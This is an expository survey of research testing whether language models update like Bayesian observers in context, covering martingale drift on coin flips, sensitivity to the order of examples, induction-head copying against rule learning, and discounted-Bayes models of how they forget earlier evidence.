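In each coin prompt, the researchers told the model that the flips were independent and came from one coin with an unknown probability of landing 1. They then listed 20, 50 or 100 flips from a coin whose true probability was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each model generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the list. The researchers ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference with a uniform prior to find the range of results that chance alone would produce.

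They measured drift as the average of each continuation's first half minus the average of its second half. They also checked whether a generated flip was as closely related to later flips as to the next one, and measured how much the share of 1s varied between continuations. This spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the coin and should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples.

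The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 observed flips, most models stayed within the reference range for 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from the range were more common over 100 generated flips. In a run with 1,000 generated flips, Llama-2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards 1.

Other data gave clearer failures. When the observations were numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 and a stated variance of 1, every model but GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-3.5's numbers instead had too low a variance, 0.71, when uncertainty about the mean can only raise the predictive variance above 1. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on patient records listing fever and diagnosis. The spread between continuations also shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 as the coin data grew. With few flips, GPT-3.5's spread was too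 small. A Bayesian learner would need a strong prior near the true value to produce this, but that prior would also have kept the spread small later.

The coin results are weaker evidence than the researchers' word "falsified" suggests. Most of the failures came in long continuations, where the model relied increasingly on its own output. As Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each flip has a 22 per cent chance of making one within 25 flips and a 63 per cent chance within 100. They removed outlying continuations to limit this effect, but failures at that length are still poor evidence of how well a model updates on 50 flips supplied by a user. The bell-curve failures are harder to explain this way, because they came in continuations half as long as the data.

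*From Drift to Coherence* found almost the opposite time course in a more ordinary task. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. But on commonsense questions, this procedure was right only 50 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent when the model answered once in the usual way. Starting the list with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. Repeated answers contain no new evidence about the question, so this experiment tests self-consistency rather than learning from data.

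### Does the model think the flips are exchangeable?

The martingale test checks two assumptions at once, that the model is Bayesian and that it treats the data as exchangeable. A perfect Bayesian who suspects the dealer of swapping coins will fail it, because her expected prediction changes as she allows for a swap. If she is 90 per cent sure that the next flip will come from the heads-heavy coin, she gives heads a probability of 0.74. For the flip after that, she is only 82 per cent sure of the coin, because the dealer may have swapped it, so she gives heads 0.69.

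Falck and colleagues tried to rule this out by stating in the prompt that the flips were independent and identically distributed. The models may not have fully relied on that statement, since *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that flips in the prompt outweighed explicit statements about a coin's bias. A model might therefore still assign some probability to the sequence not being a series of coin flips. But it is hard to think of a sensible alternative hypothesis that would lead it to expect more and more 1s as the sequence went on.

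This defence can also make every language model count as perfectly Bayesian. A model that gives each next token a probability also gives every whole sequence a probability, and its predictions are correct conditional probabilities under that distribution. Calling a model Bayesian is therefore informative only if we specify the hypotheses, and for a prompt about one coin the obvious hypotheses are the possible biases. By that standard, the violations are real. They show that the models did not treat the flips as the prompt described them, but not that the models cannot weigh evidence.

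Beliefs about a fixed fact are better to test, because a Bayesian's probability for a fixed hypothesis has the martingale property even when the data are not exchangeable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studies models that propose experiments and then see the results. It measures whether the size of a belief predicts its next change, which it should not. Most of the initial belief disappeared at the first update, and later updates were better calibrated. But the martingale property holds on average over outcomes the learner itself expects, and these outcomes came from outside the model. An overconfident prior would therefore also lead to predictable corrections, even with faultless updating.

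### Bayesian on average over orderings

Even a Bayesian observer who trusts the prompt completely must make the same prediction whatever the order of the flips, and language models generally do not. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this but argue that it matters less than it seems. They ask how much the dependence on order adds to the model's cross-entropy loss.

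Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the data come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over orderings. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J is the extra loss from using a single ordering instead of the average, and it is never negative. Suppose the right probability of heads is 0.75 and a model gives 0.85 for one ordering and 0.65 for another. The average is exactly right, so the model is Bayesian in expectation and the first term on the right is zero. But it is not Bayesian for either ordering, and using only one ordering loses 0.041 bits per prediction on average, all of it from J.

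Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on coin flips written as 0s and 1s. With a single ordering of 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the reference. After averaging over orderings, the divergence was 0.002 bits. The two figures measure KL divergence in opposite directions, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

With so many flips, raw frequencies would predict about as well as Bayes' rule, so we can't tell from these figures which one the model resembles. Short prompts make the difference easier to see. After four flips, the averaged predictions were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies. The model gave some probability to outcomes that had not yet appeared, whereas raw frequencies give them zero.

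The researchers also found the counts inside the network, and the model was evidently using them as something like a tally. They paired prompts that had different counts and copied a small part of the network's activity from the first prompt's run into the second's. This moved the second prompt's prediction 85 to 88 per cent of the way to the first's, while copying in random activity of the same size had almost no effect.

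### Why position changes the prediction

Attention combines information from earlier tokens in a weighted average. If the weights and contents depended only on whether each token was a head or a tail, eight heads and two tails would give the same average in any order. But language depends on word order, so transformers also receive a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands. In a simplified model that Chlon and colleagues describe, the prediction depends on

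u = (1/t) Σᵢ xᵢ PE(i)

where t is the number of flips, xᵢ is 1 for a head and 0 for a tail, and PE(i) is the encoding of position i. Moving a head from position 2 to position 9 changes u even though the count stays the same. The bound they derive on the resulting variation shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so order should matter less in longer prompts.

They tested the idea by training small transformers on coin flips. Without a positional encoding, the variance of predictions across orderings was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. With each of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. But these small networks were built to ignore order when they had no encoding. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and with several layers that restriction makes order matter even without an encoding.

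Restarting the position count at each example in the prompt, without changing Qwen2.5-7B's weights, reduced the variance across orderings about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. It also made the predictions slightly worse, raising cross-entropy from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The model needs position information for some tasks, and it also uses that information in tasks where position is irrelevant.

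Despite the encoding, a model's predictions can be almost unaffected by order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Shuffling earlier trials barely changed their predictions when each trial was an independent judgement of which of three objects was the odd one out. Shuffling did change their predictions in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, so order should matter.

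The reply supports a weaker version of the Bayesian view, in which a model's predictions approximate Bayesian ones and take little computation. But cross-entropy penalizes even sizable errors in belief only lightly. The 0.020 bits that the 7-billion-parameter model lost after 256 flips correspond to an average error of about four percentage points in the probability of heads. Near 0.75, a Bayesian with that much data would need to see roughly fifty more heads in a row to change its estimate by that amount.

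The reply also does not overturn much of the earlier result. Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed flips for every continuation in their martingale tests, so the drift they found persisted despite some averaging over orderings. A user normally gets a prediction from one ordering, and how much worse that prediction is than an average depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, averaging the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B over 16 orderings of the worked examples reduced the loss by only 0.002. When the model answered factual questions from a set of retrieved passages, shuffling and averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 per token, compared with 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

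### Checking a model against its own numbers

Bayes' rule requires neither exchangeable data nor an agreed prior if the model supplies its own prior and likelihoods. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' posteriors follow from the models' own priors and likelihoods. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the researchers elicited both for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured the KL divergence between the result and the posterior the model gave. They call this deviation the information processing gap.

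Suppose a model assigns equal probability to flu and a cold, and puts the chance of a high fever at 90 per cent with flu and 10 per cent with a cold. When told that the patient has a high fever, it should raise the probability of flu to 90 per cent. If it gives 70 per cent, the error is in the update, because the prior and likelihoods are the model's own.

Some of the ways Chen and colleagues had the models take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while in others the models seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better performance on the task than exact calculation did, probably because the models' stated likelihoods are wrong. If a high fever really occurs in 60 per cent of flu cases and 25 per cent of colds, the correct posterior is 0.71. The model that gave 0.7 was almost exactly right, even though its answer did not follow from its stated likelihoods.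 Applying Bayes' rule to those likelihoods would have given a less accurate answer. A gap between a model's update and the Bayesian calculation therefore shows that its numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them are wrong.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) also finds large departures from Bayes' rule, but its results are less favorable to the heuristics. Models' priors were often more accurate than the posteriors they reached with extra information. The two findings are compatible, since a heuristic can be more accurate than applying Bayes' rule exactly to inaccurate probabilities and still be less accurate than ignoring the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* is more encouraging, finding that larger and more capable pretrained models update more coherently across five model families. But it measures coherence with a correlation, which cannot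 detect uniformly weak updates.

Agreement with Bayes' rule can also be too easy to achieve. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a set of psychology experiments in which people gave priors, likelihoods and posteriors about a person described in a short scenario. In one experiment, 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite because it assigned the evidence zero probability under one alternative. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so a model that answers "certain" matches the rule without having weighed the evidence against the prior.

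A stricter check is whether the factors by which two pieces of evidence change the odds multiply, as they should if the evidence is independent given the hypothesis. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this with pairs of short study descriptions, identical except that one supports a claim and the other refutes it. With reasoning mode off, the open model Qwen3's combined update differed from the product of its two separate updates by 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds. Further training reduced the error. Some of the error may be reasonable, because a reader who sees two otherwise identical studies with opposite results has grounds to doubt both.

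## The view that models continue patterns familiar from training

One view is that a model only copies nearby text or continues kinds of sequence familiar from training. This is a claim about how the network produces its predictions, whereas whether a model obeys Bayes' rule is a question about the predictions themselves. If this view is right, a model can learn from a prompt only what its training prepared it to learn.

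Familiarity affects a model's answers. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, gave Meta's Llama 2 six countries with their capitals and asked for the capital of a seventh. The model was right 96 per cent of the time when the capital was also the country's largest city, but only 58 per cent when it wasn't. In half the examples in each prompt, the capital wasn't the largest city, so the prompt made clear that the question was about capitals. But some of the errors may come from gaps in the model's knowledge of smaller cities, so better tests use meaningless symbols.

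### How attention heads copy

Suppose a prompt reads "red 7 blue 4 red". A circuit called an induction head predicts 7 in two steps. First, an attention head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding 7 also contains the information that "red" came before. Then, at the final "red", a head in a later layer attends to the 7 because it follows an earlier "red", and raises the probability that 7 comes next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough, because the 7 and the final "red" initially share no information that attention could match.

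This copying works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports separate heads that copy whole words by meaning rather than literally and help with tasks such as translation. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

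Matching only the last token is often not enough. In 0010010010, the last symbol is 0, and the earlier 0s were followed by 0 three times and by 1 three times. The last two symbols, 10, are more informative because 0 followed both of their earlier appearances. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol by counting what followed earlier copies of the last n − 1 symbols.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found attention heads that gather these statistics. They trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, each produced by a small machine that moves between hidden states. In an eight-layer network, heads in layers 2 and 3 passed along the identities of the two preceding symbols. A head in layer 5 then attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the latest two symbols. It did not single out symbols that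 the machine had produced from the same hidden state, which one might expect it to do if the network had worked out the machine.

A 12-layer transformer's predictions were also closer to those of an n-gram model than to the true probabilities. Over the first 100 symbols, their average total variation distance was 0.36 from the true probabilities, 0.21 from the predictions of a three-symbol n-gram model, and 0.16 from those of a small network that saw only n-gram frequencies and learned how to weight them. N-gram statistics are useful for ordinary text too. Adding ready-made n-gram heads to a 340-million-parameter language model lowered its perplexity, the exponential of its cross-entropy, by 6.7 per cent.

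This is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence against Bayesian updating. Early in a prompt, even an ideal observer would be far from the true probabilities, because many languages would still fit the data. The right comparison is with the posterior predictive, but Akyürek and colleagues note that nobody has an efficient way to compute it for this task. Bayes' rule can also require counting. For a Markov rule that depends on the last two symbols, the counts of which symbols follow each pair contain nearly all the evidence, and a Bayesian would add a small constant to each count, as with the coin.

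Raw counting differs from Bayesian updating when the string might have no pattern. The string 001001001 ends in 01, and a 0 followed both earlier copies of 01, so a raw count gives a probability of 1 that the next symbol is 0. The observer who began with a prior of 1/1000 for the repeating machine gives a probability of only 0.67 that the next symbol is 0.

### A rule missing from the training data

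In a prompt such as "a b b c d d e f", where every letter stands for a different, arbitrary token, the examples suggest that the third item in each group repeats the second, so the answer should be f. A model cannot find this answer by copying what followed an earlier match, because the final f has not appeared earlier in the prompt. Wibisono and Wang used this task to show how much training can limit a network.

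Their training sentences all had the form

a₁b₁a₁ a₂b₂a₂ … a_N b_N a_N

with the two tokens in each block always different and each pair drawn independently of the others. The pairs in the test prompts were new, but every token had appeared first in some training pair. The theorem concerns a network that receives position information, is large enough to reach the lowest possible training loss, and does reach it. Given the prompt

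a₁b₁b₁ a₂b₂b₂ … a_ℓ b_ℓ

such a network predicts a_ℓ instead of b_ℓ, for every ℓ from 1 to N. More examples of the new pattern don't help.

The proof treats each position's loss separately. Since the blocks are independent, earlier blocks give no information about the current one. At the third position of a block, the network can reach zero loss by repeating the token two places back. It does the same in the test prompt and outputs e.

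But the training loss constrains predictions only for sequences that can occur in training, and "a b b" cannot. The argument therefore holds only if the network also applies the positional pattern it learned to new prompts. Experiments support this assumption for small transformers. Wibisono and Wang trained networks on 50,000 sentences, using one or five layers, two embedding sizes and two kinds of positional encoding. Accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.01 in every case.

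The result was very different after a small change to the training data, in which sentences repeated either the first or the second token of each block with equal frequency. The best five-layer network then completed the two patterns correctly 97 and 98 per cent of the time. A one-layer network completed only about half of each correctly, which is consistent with an induction head needing two layers.

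We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about general language models, whose training text contains many kinds of repetition. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B almost the same task, with two complete examples made of random tokens. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

They also traced how the model did it. In "a b b c d d e f", heads in early layers mark the third token of each example as a repeat of the second, whatever the token is. Heads in middle layers then apply induction to these roles and predict that another "second item" comes next. Later heads retrieve the token that has this role in the current group, which is f. So a general model can follow a rule that literal copying would miss by doing something very like copying at a more abstract level.

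### What a zero prior can explain

A defender of the Bayesian view can accept the theorem. If every training sentence repeats the first token, a network that learns its prior from training will give the other rule a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The same explanation could apply to the small GINC networks that failed on concepts outside their pretraining family.

Any prior above zero would make a large difference. Suppose a learner assumes that 1 per cent of blocks end in a random token from a vocabulary of 20, and gives the "repeat the second" rule a prior of one in a million. Each "a b b" block is then about 2,000 times as likely under that rule as under the familiar one. After two such blocks, the posterior probability of the "repeat the second" rule is about 0.8.

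But this reply can be used to explain away almost any failure if we can choose the prior after seeing the failure. It is useful only when we know what the training data contained, and some failures in those cases are hard to explain with a prior.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) examined a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to learn miniature languages from a prompt. Some words in these languages stand for coloured discs, and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Systematicity here means that someone who understands one combination can also understand the others, as a person who understands "John saw Mary" can understand "Mary saw John".

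The network learned to repeat a disc two to eight times, the range used in training, but not one or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any fourfold repetitions, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though it had seen shorter and longer repetitions. A prior probability of zero for rules missing from training would explain this, although we would expect a person to infer the fourfold rule from the others.

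This view doesn't explain the failures on familiar rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 test strings using the same operations as the original evaluation and tested the network on them with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one form of string, its accuracy was 62 per cent when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. The colours are interchangeable under the rules, so an ideal learner should do equally well with both. Some of the wrong answers to this string are possible if the words are grouped differently, but that ambiguity is the same for every colour.

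The network was small and specialised, so these numbers don't apply to current language models, but they show that a network can score well on a chosen set of prompts without learning the rules that generated them.

### When copying and the rule disagree

General models have seen far more patterns, and the question for them is whether they follow the evidence for a rule when a similar example suggests something else. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tests this with prompts in which following the rule and copying the closest example give different answers. One prompt assigns the endings "-or" to big, "-il" to small, "-um" to one and "-nak" to many. It shows "big one zud" becoming "zud-or-um", along with examples of two other combinations, and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest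 example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't rely on memorised answers.

Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine a model's preference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions.

Copying also did not seem to be hiding a correct answer the model already had. A 360-million-parameter model never produced the right form, even when the researchers trained it with a penalty that stopped ten copying heads from attending to the misleading ending. Copies of OLMo-2-7B saved during training show that after 336 to 630 billion tokens, the word "many" began to influence the answer more than the misleading ending did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct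 form without being given options only at about 3.6 trillion. Copying and following a rule may therefore be stages in one model's development, so it is risky to apply either description to language models in general.

After seeing the same answer repeatedly, a model can give it again even when the next question has a different answer. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, drawing on the A-not-B error, in which infants keep reaching for a toy in box A after watching someone move it to box B. The researchers showed models a series of two-option questions whose correct answers were all A, followed by one whose answer was B. With 25 examples, Llama3-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions was 6 per cent, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary examples. The drop was smaller for Llama3-70B, from 28 to 24 per cent, and for Llama3-8B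 on easy science questions, from 96 to 90 per cent.

Han and colleagues interpret this as a failure to suppress a habit, but a Bayesian might also answer A. If the answers were placed at random, 25 As in a row would have a probability of about one in 34 million. Someone who gave an all-A answer key a prior of one in a million would reach the last question with odds of about 68 to 1 on A. They should answer B only if working out the problem gave them stronger evidence for B than that. This explains why the effect was small on questions the model could answer easily. The experiment shows that a pattern in the answers can outweigh a model's knowledge, but not whether the model copied the pattern or inferred it.

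In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine formal tasks, giving them up to 100 examples and collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks included checking whether a string contains "abcabb", whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a set of moves solves a maze. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95 per cent.

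The best average accuracy was 94 per cent for finding "abcabb", 63 per cent for mazes and 61 per cent for reversal. A simple method that compares each new case with its nearest labelled neighbours reached 72 per cent on reversal. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompt had the model write out intermediate steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but one that relies too much on incidental regularities in the prompt.

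Some of the results count against the idea that models merely recognise a task they already know. If they did, a few examples should be enough, but average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models were nearly as accurate as with normal prompts once they had enough examples, so they must have been learning much from the examples. The study excluded reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still be sensitive to such changes.

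### A prediction that would separate the views

Testing a network on a rule that was rare in training can distinguish the two views, whereas both predict failure on a rule that was absent. Suppose one training sentence in a thousand repeats the second token of every block, all the others repeat the first, and a test prompt begins "a b b c d". The common sentences never contain "a b b", so the first block rules them out, and an ideal Bayesian should predict d almost with certainty. A network that continues the most familiar pattern would predict c.

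If the training data also contained occasional slips, the Bayesian would need more blocks, but the number would grow only with the logarithm of the rule's rarity. With the slip rate used earlier, making the rule a thousand times rarer should require about one extra block. A much longer delay, or a failure that persisted no matter how many blocks the prompt contained, would favour the pattern-continuation view. In Wibisono and Wang's training data, the second pattern appeared either never or half the time, so their results don't show which view is right.

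In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ran a related test of whether networks rely on particular tokens or use the abstract rule. They trained transformers on both the "a b a" and "a b b" patterns, but in some training sets each token appeared only in the "a" role or only in the "b" role. At test time they reversed the roles, so a network should fail if it had learned which tokens play which role, but not if it had learned the rule. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, and those trained with much larger vocabularies passed. However, the biased training data fitted both explanations perfectly, so a network that failed had not necessarily weighed its evidence badly.

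Even without that bias, high accuracy did not guarantee that a network was using the rule. Li and Webb altered the internal activity that marks a token's role and checked whether the network's answer switched to the one the other rule would give. With 100 tokens, when the network first became accurate, the answer switched only 5 per cent of the time with two rules, compared with 95 per cent with ten. The two-rule networks eventually came to use the rule, but only after training had continued long after their accuracy stopped improving.

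## Coins and dice: is the error in the prior or in the update?

Predicting coin flips is an easier test for a language model than inferring an unfamiliar rule. The model's training data includes a lot of text about coins, so it only has to infer one number from the prompt, the chance of heads. If its prediction is still wrong after a hundred flips, it either started from a bad prior or updated by the wrong amount, and researchers disagree about which.

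### A lean towards heads

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* attributes the error to the prior. The researchers tested open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, most of them in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model 50 versions of an unfinished sentence about a coin, such as "The coin flip resulted in", and measured the probability it assigned to "heads" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed heads had little effect on the pretrained models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed heads.

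Actual flips had more effect. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, and more flips helped further, although some error remained after 100. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was mostly further from the target than the smaller ones.

To study the updates, the researchers used a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads was 75 per cent for the first fifty and 25 per cent for the rest. The models' predictions moved in the right direction, and the researchers conclude that most deviations come from poor priors, not faulty updates. But the predictions did not match those of an exact Bayesian observer who assumed the coin's bias was fixed. The match was close, and in some cases almost perfect, only when the researchers let the observer forget earlier flips.

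### A memory that fades

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, turned forgetting into a general account of how models update. Before each new observation, their observer weakens its current belief:

p′(θ) ∝ p(θ)^γ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 leaves the belief alone, and a smaller one flattens it. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation as usual. For a coin with a uniform prior, the result is a weighted count in which the latest flip counts as 1, the one before it as γ, the one before that as γ², and so on:

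P(heads) = (1 + Σ γⁱ xᵢ) / (2 + Σ γⁱ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the flip i places before the latest was heads and 0 if it was tails. With a factor of 0.8, the four flips HHTT have weights of 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The heads add up to 1.152 and the tails to 1.8, so the predicted probability of heads is 2.152/4.952, or 0.43. For TTHH it is 0.57. An exact observer of a fixed coin would predict 0.5 in both cases.

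Forgetting also limits how much an observer can learn. With a factor of 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … never add up to more than 10, so after a few dozen flips the observer stops becoming more certain. If the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, ten flips' worth of evidence contains 7.5 heads on average. The prediction therefore averages about (1 + 7.5)/(2 + 10) = 0.71 and typically differs from that by about 8 percentage points, however long the sequence. An exact observer's typical error falls to 4 points after 100 flips and to 1.4 after 1,000.

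*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* uses a slightly different formula, in which the prior fades along with the earlier flips. The observer keeps a count of heads and a count of tails. At each flip, it multiplies both counts by γ, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its prediction then averages 0.75 in the long run instead of 0.71, but varies a little more. After many flips, each new flip moves the prediction a fraction 1 − γ of the way towards its outcome, so this observer passes the martingale test.

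The table lists each factor γ that the researchers fitted to the changing sequence and the largest total weight it allows, 1/(1 − γ).

| Model | Fitted discount factor | Largest total weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
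| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

According to the paper, instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory, and Zhang and colleagues report the same for their own tasks. Llama and Gemma fit this pattern, but instruction tuning lengthens Mistral's memory.

These factors are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion about priors. If Llama-3.1-8B forgets at this rate, its prior has only 8 per cent of its original weight after twenty flips, so an initial bias towards heads cannot explain errors that remain after 100 flips. Forgetting can explain those errors, because a learner with that factor would typically be off by 11 percentage points on a fixed coin with 75 per cent heads, no matter how many flips it saw. With the factor for the instruction-tuned version, it would typically be off by 26 points.

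Zhang and colleagues fitted six models on two other tasks, one with a die whose favoured face changed after fifty rolls and one with numbers drawn from a bell curve whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. All the fitted factors were below 1, which indicates forgetting. The researchers typically attribute less than 13 per cent of the total error to updating, but they measure updating error as the distance between a model and its own best-fitting forgetful observer. They count the forgetting itself as "model misspecification", along with the error that any learner makes while it has little data. The low percentage therefore shows that forgetting describes these models well, but not that they update correctly.

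The two papers' findings on the role of attention also differ. In the coin experiments, attention to a stretch of flips was unrelated to how good the estimate was, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.03. Zhang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B attended more to past die rolls, its predictions were closer to the forgetful observer's, with a correlation of −0.85. But they compared successive steps of a sequence, and both quantities may change just because the sequence is getting longer.

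### When forgetting is reasonable

When a coin's bias can change, as the dealer's could, the right amount of forgetting depends on how often it changes and by how much. For the sequence that goes from 75 to 25 per cent heads, a rough calculation suggests that the best constant factor, judged by squared error, is a little under 0.9. A higher factor makes the observer slow to notice the change, and a lower one makes it overreact to single flips. Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct all have factors close to this value, so they may have been forgetting at about the right rate for the sequence they saw.

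The other five models discounted earlier flips much faster than that. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's factor means that its estimate moves 69 per cent of the way towards the latest outcome after every flip. This might suit a source whose outcomes almost always repeat for short stretches, but not a coin that lands heads three times in four.

A low fitted factor also doesn't prove forgetting. An ideal observer who thinks that coins usually keep their bias but occasionally change would use all of the first fifty flips, notice the change within a couple of dozen more, and then disregard the old ones. A single constant factor fitted to her predictions would be below 1, even though she discarded flips only with good reason. Fitting the first fifty flips separately would distinguish her from someone who is always forgetting.

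Zhang and colleagues also capped the factor at 1, so a model that gave too much weight to early evidence could score no higher than a perfect observer, and any random variation around perfect memory would pull the average below 1. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) avoids this problem with a memory parameter that is zero for exact accumulation, positive for forgetting, and negative for giving too much weight to early evidence.

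### Small models too cautious, large ones too sure

Samanta and colleagues compared seven instruction-tuned models with an exact Bayesian observer that had a uniform prior. The models were Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each was given 100 flips from coins with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of heads. Each coin's bias was fixed, so forgetting earlier flips could only do harm. In the main version, the flips arrived one message at a time, and the reply to each was "Noted." To get a prediction, the researchers added the running totals and asked for the next flip.

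The predictions for the three coins separated as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger models frequently gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the reference probability was still moderate.

Either the prior or the update could explain the small models' caution. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the experienced coin-handler would predict heads with probability 0.63, while the reference predicts 0.75. The prompt described the coin as having "an unknown bias", which makes such a strong prior less reasonable but does not rule it out. Forgetting is a less likely cause here than in the earlier experiments, because the prompt included the totals.

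The smallest Qwen model's error depended heavily on how many flips each message contained. Its predictions differed from the reference by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all 100 in one message. Always answering 50 per cent would give an average error of about 17 points, so the model did only slightly better than that with ten flips per message and much worse with one. Since the evidence was the same each time, neither a fixed prior nor a fixed discount factor can explain the difference.

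The large models' overconfidence may have more to do with the prompt, which told them to predict the next flip and respond with only A or B. For the coin with 75 per cent heads, a model tuned to give the best answer would put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it had estimated the bias perfectly. Samanta and colleagues treat the probability of the chosen letter as the model's estimate, so their experiment cannot distinguish a correct choice from an exaggerated belief. Asking the same models for a percentage would help to distinguish them.

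### Updates about authors and slot machines

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* compares a model's updates with those implied by its own likelihoods. In one example, the model reads a conversation about literature and completes the sentence "My favourite author is". The observed update is the change in the log odds between two names, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, after the speaker expresses a liking for "social observers". To get the expected update, the researchers state the favourite author first and measure how much more probable the remark about social observers is after one name than after the other.

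The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories, it ranged from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters, and it closely tracked the logarithm of model size. The researchers chose a correlation because a plain error measure favors vague predictions. A model that gave every word the same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero, and so no error. They suspect this is why Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who used an error measure, found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

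The slope of the line relating observed to expected updates measures how large the observed updates are. It should be 1, but in the published comparison of small and large models it was between 0.30 and 0.48. At Llama 3.1 8B's slope of 0.46, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by less than 3. The measurement may exaggerate this apparent under-updating, because the likelihood of a whole sentence depends on its style and wording as well as its content, and this noise in the expected updates flattens the fitted line. The researchers also found smaller slopes for less probable evidence, but did not determine the cause.

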